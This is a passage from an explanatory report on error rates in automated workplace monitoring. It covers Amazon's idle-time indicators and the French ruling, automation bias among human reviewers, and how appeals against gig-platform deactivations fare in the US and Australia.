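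Averaging time off task over many shifts reduces the effect of bad luck. Suppose a blameless worker normally has 10 minutes off task per shift, but each shift has a 1 in 20 chance of a breakdown that adds 50 minutes. The employer issues a warning for anything over 30 minutes. If the employer judges each shift separately, this worker has a 64% chance of at least one warning over 20 shifts. If it uses the average of all 20 shifts, the worker gets a warning only if at least nine shifts have breakdowns, which has about a one in five million chance of happening.

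Averaging misses some real absences. A worker who disappears for three hours once in those 20 shifts adds only nine minutes to the average, and gets no warning if the rest of the record is normal. An employer could keep a separate rule for very long gaps, as long as somebody checks what caused them.

Averaging doesn't help workers whose innocent gaps recur, just as it didn't help the drivers in the earlier example who had a badly placed stop sign near their depot. Someone whose line jams every day, or who has a bladder condition, could average 35 minutes off task and get a warning under either rule.

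Averaging can also make a gap harder to explain. Reuters describes a New Jersey worker who received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes earlier in the same shift. The worker could still remember those six minutes and point to a cause such as a jammed conveyor. A worker who first hears about a high average several weeks later may not remember what happened. The employer could avoid this by asking about long gaps the same day, without treating the question as discipline.

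It is unclear how much the change affected daily practice. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees describe managers who ask about gaps of a few minutes, but some interviewees may have been remembering how things worked before 2021.

### The French case

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected Amazon's French warehouses in 2019 and fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators that it considered illegal:

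- "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signals interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The first indicator treats speed as a sign of carelessness, which is sometimes right. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said he scans ten identical books in a row and then shelves them together to improve his takt time. If his scans came fast enough, the French indicator would signal an error even when the ten books were in the right place. But if he miscounted, the database would be wrong and a customer might order a book that wasn't there.

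According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon said it monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners. If each indicator had an independent 1% chance of looking bad by coincidence in a given week, a careful worker would have at least one bad indicator in about 35% of weeks.

The CNIL objected mainly to how intrusive the system was. Workers might have to justify any interruption, however short, and Amazon kept all the data for 31 days. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners, but thought that real-time data and weekly totals would be enough for coaching and assessment.

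According to SecurityWeek, Amazon responded that it measured idle time to find and fix problems in its operations, not to control every movement. This is a reasonable use of the data, but whether an alert is an error depends on what the supervisor uses it for. An alert caused by a jammed conveyor is correct if the supervisor is looking for jams, but it is a false positive if the supervisor treats it as evidence of idling. Amazon nevertheless said it would switch off the speed alert and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes.

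Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The court found that the speed indicator did not force anyone to work at a particular pace. It considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because the indicator excluded short pauses and did not govern legally required breaks. It described the latency indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, as covering scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks. But it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had failed to justify keeping all the indicators for 31 days.

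Both decisions were about how much monitoring is proportionate, not how often the signals are wrong. The limits on data could even make mistakes harder to correct. A worker accused of 90 idle minutes in a week needs to know when those minutes occurred to show that a conveyor was down, and a weekly total doesn't include the times. One solution would be to delete most of the detailed data quickly but keep whatever supports a write-up until the worker has had a chance to dispute it.

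### What the numbers allow

The totals from the three American warehouses can be used to calculate how many wrongful disciplines a given error rate would produce. If 5% of the Staten Island disciplines were wrong, that would be 650 in a year, or about one for every eight workers. At 20%, it would be about one for every two. But there is no good basis for choosing between these percentages, because the leaked and disclosed notices aren't known to be a representative sample, and workers' interviews explain how errors happen without establishing how common they are.

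Data on withdrawn write-ups would help, but Amazon doesn't seem to have published any. It would probably underestimate how many write-ups are wrong, because some workers don't dispute a wrong write-up and some disputes fail when the worker is right. Checking a random sample of gaps in scanning against conveyor logs and supervisors' notes would work better, at least for gaps that left some record outside the scanner data.

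Slowness raises a different problem from idling because the target can depend on how fast coworkers are. Amazon says it bases its goals on what most of the team is achieving. Suppose an employer sets the target at a pace that 95% of its workers reach. The other 5% miss it, and if everyone speeds up, the employer raises the target and 5% miss it again. Unlike drivers, who can make stop-sign violations rare by driving better, these workers can't lower the base rate by working faster, because the employer has fixed it at 5%.

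If the scans are accurate, every flag under this rule is correct in a narrow sense, because the infraction is having a low number. That doesn't mean the worker is slow. Suppose 100 equally capable workers have weekly rates that differ only by luck, such as who gets the heavy items, and the employer flags the bottom five each week. Over a year, each worker has a 93% chance of at least one flag, and about 4.5% of them get six or more.

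Real workers differ in speed. If luck accounts for half of the variation in weekly rates, and both luck and ability follow a bell curve, about 40% of the people flagged in a given week are truly among the slowest 5%. Nearly all the others are slower than average, so the flags would be a sensible guide to who might need coaching. Averaging rates over four weeks raises the 40% to a little over 60%, which is still weak grounds for dismissing someone for being in the bottom 5%.

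An employer could instead set a fixed target that any trained worker can safely meet. Nobody would have to miss it, and a flag would give some information about the worker's own pace, not just their rank. But if nearly everyone could meet the target, workers who were really too slow would be rare, and jams and bad luck could account for most of the flags.

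## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

A careful reviewer can remove most of the wrong flags, but people often accept a system's output when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. How well review works depends largely on what the reviewer knows besides the flag and how hard it is to disagree.

### What review does to precision

In the earlier example, the stop-sign camera raised 293 flags, of which 95 were correct and 198 were wrong. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones, while a hasty reviewer rejects 10% of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones. A third reviewer in the table rejects 56% of all flags at random, without watching the footage.

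| Reviewer | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 198 | 95 | 32% |
| Hasty | 178 | 95 | 35% |
| Careful | 40 | 90 | 70% |
| Random | 88 | 42 | 32% |

The careful reviewer and the random one reject the camera's flags equally often, but only the careful one increases the share of upheld flags that are correct. An employer therefore can't judge its reviewers by how many flags they reject.

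Even after careful review, three in ten of the remaining flags are wrong, and a manager has now approved them. For 90% of the remaining flags to be correct, a reviewer who keeps 95% of the correct flags would have to reject about 95% of the wrong ones.

Review adds less when most flags are already right. If drivers run 20% of the signs, the camera raises 1,900 correct flags and 160 wrong ones. The careful reviewer removes 128 of the wrong flags but also throws out 95 correct ones, and precision rises from 92% to 98%. The review may be worthwhile before a write-up, but probably not before a spoken reminder.

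### Why reviewers go along with the system

One reason is time. Reviewing the 293 flags takes nearly ten hours at two minutes each. At 12 seconds each it takes less than one hour, but 12 seconds may not be long enough to watch the clip. A manager who also has vans to dispatch will be tempted to hurry.

A human reviewer may also miss an error because they have only the data the software used. A manager who checks a six-minute gap in a warehouse worker's scans may have nothing to look at except the log that shows the gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes a similar problem in programming. Wang and Wang (2026) tested an AI programmer that got feedback from people who could see only what its programs produced, and the AI never completed a full task. Many different bugs could lead to the same visible result, so the feedback didn't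 help the AI find the cause.

Rejecting a flag can also be riskier for the reviewer than confirming it. If a manager clears a driver who later runs a stop sign and hits someone, the company can look up who cleared the earlier flag. If the manager confirms a wrong flag, perhaps only the driver will know. A manager who expects ten times as much trouble from wrongly clearing a driver as from wrongly confirming a flag has reason to confirm any flag that is more than about 9% likely to be correct. The invented camera's flags are 32% likely to be correct, so this manager would confirm each one unless the clip clearly showed a lawful stop.

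### Rubber stamps and scapegoats

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise fully automated systems that include people only as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is Facebook's content moderators, who typically had a few seconds to decide on each item. Another is the person supervising a self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for many emergencies.

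His third example is police searches of airline passengers flagged by software. Officers may in theory ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use the searches to test whether it works. His evidence here is thinner. He relies on conversations with knowledgeable people and an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller, rather than on records of how often officers ignored a recommendation.

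Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. It is more likely if reviewers have little time, few qualifications or poor support, if they lack relevant information, or if they must adapt to the system instead of the other way round. It is also more likely if they would take much of the blame for a failure, or if they lack the authority to change decisions or rarely use it.

How often reviewers should reject flags depends on how many of the flags are wrong. The careful reviewer in the example rejects 56% of flags when drivers run 1% of the signs, but only 11% when they run 20%. A low rejection rate is therefore a concern only if there is reason to think that many of the flags are wrong.

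Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her first case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, where operators shut off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters.

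Elish sees the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled, but press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who may have been looking at a phone.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't think operators are always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was held responsible. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software.

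A supervisor who approves forty write-ups in an afternoon could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's mistake if one of them is wrong. The Amazon managers who disciplined warehouse workers they should have coached may have used poor judgement, or they may have had little time or freedom to do anything else. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to the process doesn't by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't do so to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

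### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early research, much of it on aviation, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. People missed problems that the system had not flagged, and they also acted on wrong advice. Attention slipped most when people had several tasks at once. A dispatcher who reviews clips between phone calls works under the same conditions.

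People may agree with a system because it is right, so counting how often they agree isn't enough to show whether they catch its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about AI advice in pathology, describes one method in which people give their own judgement, then see the system's answer, and researchers count how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. The paper also notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task.

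The effort needed to correct an error seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A dashboard that lets a manager confirm a flag with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would probably make managers less likely to reject wrong flags.

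*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing some participants the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The paper treats this as overreliance, which may be too harsh, because the suggestions didn't make people less accurate when the model was wrong. But they didn't help much on the questions where people most needed to do better than the model.

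The most relevant experiment on personnel decisions is *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened job applicants in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White, two were from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as a check on attention. With no AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the simulated AI recommended only applicants from one group, participants chose mostly from that group in about 90% of scenarios for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status jobs.

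The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were 45% less likely to favour White applicants than without AI advice.

The experiment's design probably encouraged participants to follow the AI. The four applicants were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to disagree with it. They were also recruited online and would never work with the people they chose. A manager who watches a clip of a van obviously stopping at a stop sign has a much better reason to reject the AI's flag. But many clips are ambiguous, and a manager reviewing those is in a position closer to that of the participants.

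*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Depot managers who know their drivers may therefore do better than participants in experiments. A contractor who reviews hundreds of strangers' clips a day is more like the crowd workers.

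### When people overrule too much

Some professionals ignore good advice from an AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, some got it from one that used them, and the rest got none. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

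This scepticism didn't protect applicants from discrimination. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and the discriminatory AI's advice shifted their choices against women and Italians. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

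Research summarised in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that hiring managers often overruled recommendations because of personal bias rather than useful knowledge. In one study of judges, nearly all could have made better decisions by always following the algorithm. A manager who dismisses flags against friends and confirms those against everyone else might reject many flags without making discipline any fairer.

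But people can also improve on a system's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a group of judges who outperformed an algorithm. To find out why, researchers collected facts that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions but worse at predicting the less successful judges' decisions. The successful judges apparently used information that the algorithm lacked, and used it well.

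According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed the wrong one, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They presumably also had information about the family from the call.

In the Queensland traffic-camera programme, reviewers rejected about 95% of the photos the AI sent them. The Queensland Audit Office counts this review among the programme's safeguards, though it found that the transport department was not effectively managing some of the system's ethical risks. The reviewers would have learned quickly that most of the photos they received would not lead to a fine. They also had no reason to worry that clearing a motorist would displease the motorist's employer.

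### What makes review work

Adam-Prassl (2026) argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that Europe's legal right to a human decision has failed on all counts, including accuracy, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. The examples of the judges and the hotline workers suggest that people can make decisions more accurate, but the people in those examples had information that the system didn't.

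Without such information, even a fully attentive reviewer can miss errors. Suppose the footage can't disprove a third of the camera's 198 wrong flags, perhaps because it doesn't show which road the sign faces. A reviewer who rejects all the other wrong flags and keeps every correct one is left with 66 wrong flags and 95 correct ones, a precision of 59%. Improving on this would require other evidence, such as the driver's account or a visit to the junction. In a warehouse, that evidence might come from the conveyor's maintenance log or from asking the worker, as some managers in Cheon and Erickson's interviews did.

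Reviewers can also mistake agreement for extra evidence. Radiologists in one study summarised in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* gained nothing on average from AI predictions, partly because of "correlation neglect", which means treating related evidence as independent. A manager who glances at a blurry clip and agrees with the camera may think the offence has been confirmed twice, when both judgements come from the same few seconds of video. Adding a second human reviewer who is as good as the careful reviewer and makes unrelated mistakes raises precision from 70% to about 92%, but precision hardly rises if both reviewers misread the same clips.

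Reviewers also need to know how often the flags are wrong. Suppose a clip is unclear, but a lawful stop is three times as likely as a violation to produce a clip like it. A manager who takes the vendor's "98% accurate" to mean that 98% of flags are correct would still conclude that the driver is about 94% likely to be guilty. A manager who knows that only 32% of flags are correct would put it at about 14%. The two could watch the clip equally carefully and reach opposite decisions.

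An employer could reduce the flag's influence by having reviewers judge each clip before they see whether the camera flagged it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which interfaces that made people think first reduced overreliance on AI, though people liked them less. For this to work well, the queue would need to include some unflagged stops, because otherwise reviewers would know that every clip had been flagged.

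An employer can find time for review more easily if it doesn't give every flag the same attention. Flags that only trigger a reminder may need no review. If 20 drivers a week are close to a write-up, spending ten minutes on each would take a manager a little over three hours.

The reviewer must also be able to remove the flag from the score, not just add a comment, and rejecting a flag should take no more effort than confirming it. Unlimited discretion would invite favouritism, so an employer could reasonably ask for a short written reason for either decision.

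Finally, the employer needs a record of reversals and the reasons for them. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a log of approvals and rejections alone can't distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. The employer can tell them apart by giving reviewers clips with known answers. If a reviewer clears 40 of 50 clips known to show lawful stops, the true rate at which they clear such clips is probably between about 67% and 89%, far better than the hasty reviewer's 10%. The employer should also include known violations, because a reviewer who cleared everything would get a perfect score on the lawful stops.

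The right answer is easy to establish for some questions but not for others. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that automation bias is hard to prove when people disagree about what the right decision would have been. An employer can measure a van's speed to find out whether it stopped. But before it can test whether reviewers correctly excuse a driver who stopped past the line to see around a bush, it has to decide whether its rule allows that.

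## What happens when workers appeal?

The best records of appeals concern drivers and couriers whose accounts were deactivated by platforms such as Uber. Drivers who appeal to a body outside the company, with a union's help, often win. Few seem to get their accounts back through the company's own process, but the published figures are too patchy to compare the two properly.

These records only partly apply to employees' write-ups. Deactivation stops all of a driver's income from that platform, so the driver has a strong reason to appeal, whereas a write-up may cost an employee nothing that week. Many deactivations also follow a passenger's complaint rather than a reading from a camera or scanner. The success rates below therefore can't be used to predict how often employees would win. But an employee's appeal goes through much the same steps and can fail at the same points.

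### Where an appeal can fail

To get a wrong decision corrected, a worker needs notice of it, the reasons for it, evidence to rebut them, enough time before the deadline, someone able to change the decision, money to live on in the meantime, and a remedy that covers the loss. If workers with a valid case had an independent 90% chance of getting each of these seven things, about 48% of them would fully succeed (0.9^7).

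Even the notice can be confusing. The Fair Work Commission's *Regulated Worker User Group Quarterly Update* (2025), from Australia's workplace tribunal, describes a man who delivered packages for Amazon. Amazon told him in one message that it had suspended him, and in another that it had deactivated him and his contract would end in 31 days. A third message the next day confirmed the deactivation. He counted his 21 days to appeal from the end of the contract. The tribunal ruled that the period had started with the third message, so his appeal was late, but it gave him extra time because of exceptional circumstances.

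Workers often get vague reasons or none at all. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had been deactivated. A third of those 40 got no explanation, and over a third couldn't work out how to appeal.

A worker who knows the accusation may still lack the evidence to disprove it. Lucy M., who delivered for Favor, a Texas company, told Human Rights Watch that the company deactivated her for allegedly failing to complete a delivery. She had photographs and location data showing that she had completed it, and Favor reinstated her a week later. By then she had fallen behind on her rent. A driver without photographs would have had a weaker case.

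According to Human Rights Watch, platform workers generally have to appeal through the app or by email to call-centre staff with little authority to overturn decisions. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and heard similar complaints that chat support struggled with penalties and deactivations. The workers wanted their cases to reach a person within a fixed time.

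Lost pay is the hardest part of the process to avoid. Uber and Lyft block a driver's account while they investigate a safety report, according to Capital & Main. This is reasonable if a passenger has just reported a drunk driver, since the company can't know at once who is telling the truth. But an innocent driver loses income unless the company makes up the lost earnings afterwards.

### Appeals to the company

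Self-employed drivers who deliver packages through Amazon Flex must regularly photograph themselves so that Amazon can check that nobody else is using their account. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student, describes forum posts by drivers who say they failed the check after losing weight, shaving or taking the picture in poor light. A driver has ten days to appeal and can't work in the meantime. Bajgiran writes that a bot handles the appeal and that drivers usually lose. They can then request arbitration, which typically has a $200 filing fee.

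Forum posts can't establish how often drivers lose appeals, because those who win have less reason to post. Amazon has a legitimate reason for the check, since someone using a borrowed account may never have been vetted. But even a good check will wrongly flag many honest drivers if it is frequent. One driver quoted by Bajgiran mentions a selfie every three or four days, or about 100 a year. If the software wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in 1,000, nearly 10% of honest drivers checked that often will fail at least once a year.

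A British dispute over such checks took about three years. Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, in 2021, telling him that his selfies did not match. He brought a discrimination claim with funding from Britain's equality regulator and a drivers' union. Uber settled in 2024, before a tribunal ruled on whether the software was at fault. Manjang received a payment and got his account back, but Uber denied that automated facial verification was why he lost access. Because the case settled, it did not establish how often the software fails for other couriers.

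WageIndicator describes another Uber Eats courier who waited several months for his appeal to succeed and had to work overtime elsewhere to earn 70% of his old income. An Uber spokesperson said the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days. Both accounts can be true, because the courier may be among the other 1%, or Uber may count a quick rejection as a resolution even if the courier then spends months trying to get someone to reconsider.

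In the United States, Uber says that people review every appeal. Lyft says that during its investigation it phones the driver or sends an email through which the driver can ask for a call or submit documents. POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) reports these statements and the account of Gregory Hardin, who had driven for Uber for about two years. Uber flagged his login from a new phone and deactivated him two weeks after he bought the phone. He wrote a long appeal and emailed repeatedly without success.

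The same article cites city data showing that platforms in Chicago deactivated more than 30,000 drivers between January 2019 and July 2026, and that about 3.5% of them had returned. That percentage includes drivers who never appealed, so it doesn't measure how often appeals succeed. The success rate could be up to 35% if one in ten drivers appealed, or up to 7% if half did.

Many of the drivers who were not reinstated presumably should not have been. According to an Uber safety report cited by Capital & Main, the company removed 80,000 drivers because of background checks in 2019 and 2020. But the drivers in Chicago had little chance to show that they should be reinstated. The city's rules provide for a hearing before a driver loses the licence needed for this work. Drivers told NBC Chicago that the apps bypass this hearing, because deactivation automatically suspends the licence.

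In the Texas survey, by contrast, nearly half of the 40 workers said the company eventually found that they had done nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. It may be right, but that is fewer than 20 people, and the sample wasn't random. A survey of platform workers also probably reaches more people who got their accounts back than people who lost them and left the industry.

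### Outside appeals in Washington State

In 2020, Seattle passed the first US law against unwarranted deactivation of rideshare drivers, and it took effect in July 2021. A Washington State law replaced it at the start of 2023. In *FareShare*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe how the appeals work, based on their collaboration with the drivers' union.

When a platform company deactivates a driver, it must notify the driver and explain how to contact the union. Union staff interview the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's first language, and collect messages, emails and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it deactivated the driver and try to negotiate. If that fails, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral person both sides have accepted. The company needs "just cause" for the deactivation, and the panel can make binding decisions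 and award back pay.

From July 2021 to December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for the union's representation got their deactivations overturned. Over the life of the two laws, more than 1,400 drivers have returned to work through these appeals, and drivers have recovered about $3.5 million. That is roughly $2,500 per reactivated driver, although some of the money may have gone to drivers who settled without returning.

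Washington's 80% and Chicago's 3.5% are not comparable, because Washington's figure covers only drivers who contacted the union and qualified for help, while Chicago's covers everyone the platforms deactivated. Still, at least 1,400 drivers in Washington got back to work, in a state with far more people than Chicago but a smaller main city. Some would probably have succeeded without the law, but most very likely would not have, since drivers had no clear appeals process before the reforms.

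Most cases settle before they reach the panel. The panel still gives companies a reason to settle, because a company that refuses a reasonable settlement may lose there and have to pay more. The union also counts some cases as successes even though the driver deserved deactivation, because the driver finally understood the reason.

Other states are taking similar steps. Colorado's 2024 law requires platforms to disclose their deactivation and appeals procedures, provides for an organisation to represent drivers, and requires periodic reports on deactivations. These reports could supply the totals missing elsewhere. In August 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that could lead to a new appeals process and lets drivers have union representation. According to POWER Orlando, legislators in Maryland, Virginia and Ohio are among those who have proposed or passed laws to make appeals more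 transparent. The EU has passed a law creating a right to human review, but in *EU* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still urging member states to pass the national laws needed to apply it.

### Calculating lost wages

Back pay is based on an estimate of what the driver would have earned. Under the Washington rules, the amount owed is the driver's average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before deactivation, multiplied by the number of days without access, plus 12% interest. A driver who earned $12,600 in those 84 days, or $150 a day, and was locked out for 60 days could claim $9,000 before interest.

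The sum is simple, but the numbers are hard to collect. Union staff used to photograph each week's earnings on the driver's phone and type them into a spreadsheet, sometimes losing track of which year they were looking at. Some drivers couldn't open the app because the platform had locked them out.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare, a tool that produces reports on drivers' deactivations for use in arbitration. The driver signs in to their Uber or Lyft account through it, and an outside data company copies the trip history. A lawyer then enters the dates of deactivation and reactivation, and the tool generates the report. Collecting earnings data took about 2.5 minutes instead of 25, and producing the report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours.

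During a three-month trial, 122 people connected 178 accounts, but 35 accounts (20%) failed to transfer their data. Staff also kept taking screenshots, partly because the lawyers did not yet fully trust the tool. The data was useful for more than wages. In one case, lawyers used coordinates to show that a trip the company had excluded took place in Vancouver, Washington.

The 12-week formula is quick to apply, but it can be unfair to drivers whose recent earnings were unusual. Someone who was ill for four of the 12 weeks would have an average about a third too low. If the platform neither provides the earnings nor accepts the union's evidence of them, the rules set a fixed amount of $200 a day, which rises with inflation. This encourages a platform to hand over the records of a driver who earned $150 a day, but it could save money by withholding those of a driver who earned $250.

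FareShare calculates how much money a driver lost because of a deactivation, but it doesn't determine whether the deactivation was wrongful. It saves hours of work on each case, so the same lawyers can help more drivers.

### Australia's first decisions

Under a scheme that opened in February 2025, Australian platform workers who aren't employees can apply to the Fair Work Commission within 21 days of deactivation if they have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months. Under an official code, platforms should warn workers, give them advance notice, and consider their replies before deciding whether to deactivate them. According to the Australian Government (2024), the remedies emphasize reactivation.

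Mohammad Shareef Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide, brought the first case to reach a hearing. His union, the TWU, says passengers assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. Uber deactivated him on 8 April 2025, and he applied to the Fair Work Commission 16 days later (*Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd*, 2025). Uber then restored his account and argued that he was no longer entitled to any remedy.

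In September, the Commission ruled that Uber had no valid reason for the deactivation and ordered it to restore Hotak's lost pay. He had lost about two months of work, according to Information Age. A passage quoted in TWU's *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025) says the reactivation made no difference because a platform could otherwise avoid paying by reactivating a worker at any point in the proceedings.

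One platform worker got a ruling 152 days after he applied. Zeeshan Aslam Khan, an Uber Eats courier, applied on 1 August 2025, and the Fair Work Commission ruled for him 164 days later. Employees who claimed unfair dismissal waited an average of 110.5 days for a judgment in the last quarter of 2025. Two early cases are too few to show that platform workers usually wait longer, but five months is a long wait for a courier with no other income.

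Uber has often lost because of how it handled complaints. In May 2026, the Commission reinstated a driver because Uber had told him too little about the allegations and hadn't properly investigated them (Sadler, 2026, *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*). *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes a driver who won despite more than 15 complaints because Uber hadn't followed the code.

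A ruling reported in September is more relevant to automated evidence. Passengers had accused a driver of speeding while using his phone in three incidents over four months. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber's records put him at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. The driver denied the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. The commissioner believed him, partly because the passengers did not testify and Uber had not supplied enough raw data to support its speed figures.

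Three complaints backed by speed records would be strong evidence if the records were accurate. But location data can place a car on a slow side street when it is on the main road beside it, and the raw data might have shown whether that happened here. A company that wants to rely on a flag at a hearing therefore needs to keep the raw data as well as the final number.

Uber has appealed, arguing that the commissioner relied on the driver's credibility without hearing him live and disregarded the danger of revealing who had complained. A driver who learns the time and place of an alleged offence can often identify the passenger, but without those details an innocent driver may be unable to answer the complaint. The union's national secretary said that Uber should invest in "human-led processes instead of algorithms", although this case also depended on what people had reported.

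Workers also lose some of these cases. In December 2025, the Commission rejected a courier's claim because he hadn't met the six-month requirement, according to HRD's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim*. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* describes a driver who submitted nothing beyond his application form and lost because Uber had followed the code and the complaints justified the deactivation. Fair Work Mate also reports that a driver with more than 16,000 trips lost a case involving a complaint about intoxication. But following the code doesn't guarantee that a platform will win. In another 2026 case summarised by Fair Work Mate, the commissioner found the deactivation unfair even though Uber had met the procedural requirements.

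These rulings cover only some of the disputes. Khan's case was number 185 for 2025, so if the Commission numbers cases in order, it received about 185 applications in the scheme's first five months. The TWU's national secretary wrote in Owner Driver that platforms had reactivated dozens of workers before a hearing, and that workers without representation hadn't succeeded. He has an interest in promoting union membership, but the case of the driver who submitted only a form shows how an unrepresented worker can lose.

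### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an employer issues 1,000 write-ups. Workers appeal 100 of them and win 60. That 60% success rate applies only to the appealed write-ups, and it doesn't establish how many of the other 900 were wrong.

If every ruling is right, 60 of the 100 appealed write-ups were wrong and 40 were right. The share of all 1,000 that were wrong could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 900 were all right, to 96%, if they were all wrong. The table shows four possibilities that would each produce 100 appeals and 60 reversals.

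| Wrong write-ups | Share of wrong write-ups appealed | Share of correct write-ups appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (6%) | 100% | 4% |
| 200 (20%) | 30% | 5% |
| 600 (60%) | 10% | 10% |
| 960 (96%) | 6% | 100% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where innocent and guilty workers are equally likely to appeal. Innocent workers are probably more likely to appeal, since they have a better chance of winning, so the true error rate in this example is probably below 60%. It could be slightly or much lower.

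Rulings can also be wrong, or be based on something other than whether the worker was at fault. The Commission reinstated the driver with more than 15 complaints because Uber hadn't followed the code. That doesn't mean all the complaints were false. An employer may also withdraw a correct write-up because defending it would cost too much. If some of the 60 reversals had reasons like these, the error rate could be even lower than 6%.

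In Australia, employees' success rate in unfair dismissal claims depends heavily on which cases one counts. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* lists 33 dismissals found unfair and 17 found fair, so employees won 66% of these decisions. But employees filed 4,841 claims that quarter, and 4,030 claims ended without a decision. The 33 wins equal less than 1% of the claims filed. Neither percentage measures how often employers dismiss people wrongly, because some workers never file and a settlement doesn't establish who was right.

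The same problem affects a company that uses appeals to monitor its own software. Reversals should fall if the cameras become more accurate, but they should also fall if workers give up on appealing, and the company may take the drop as a sign of success in either case.

### Does appealing pay?

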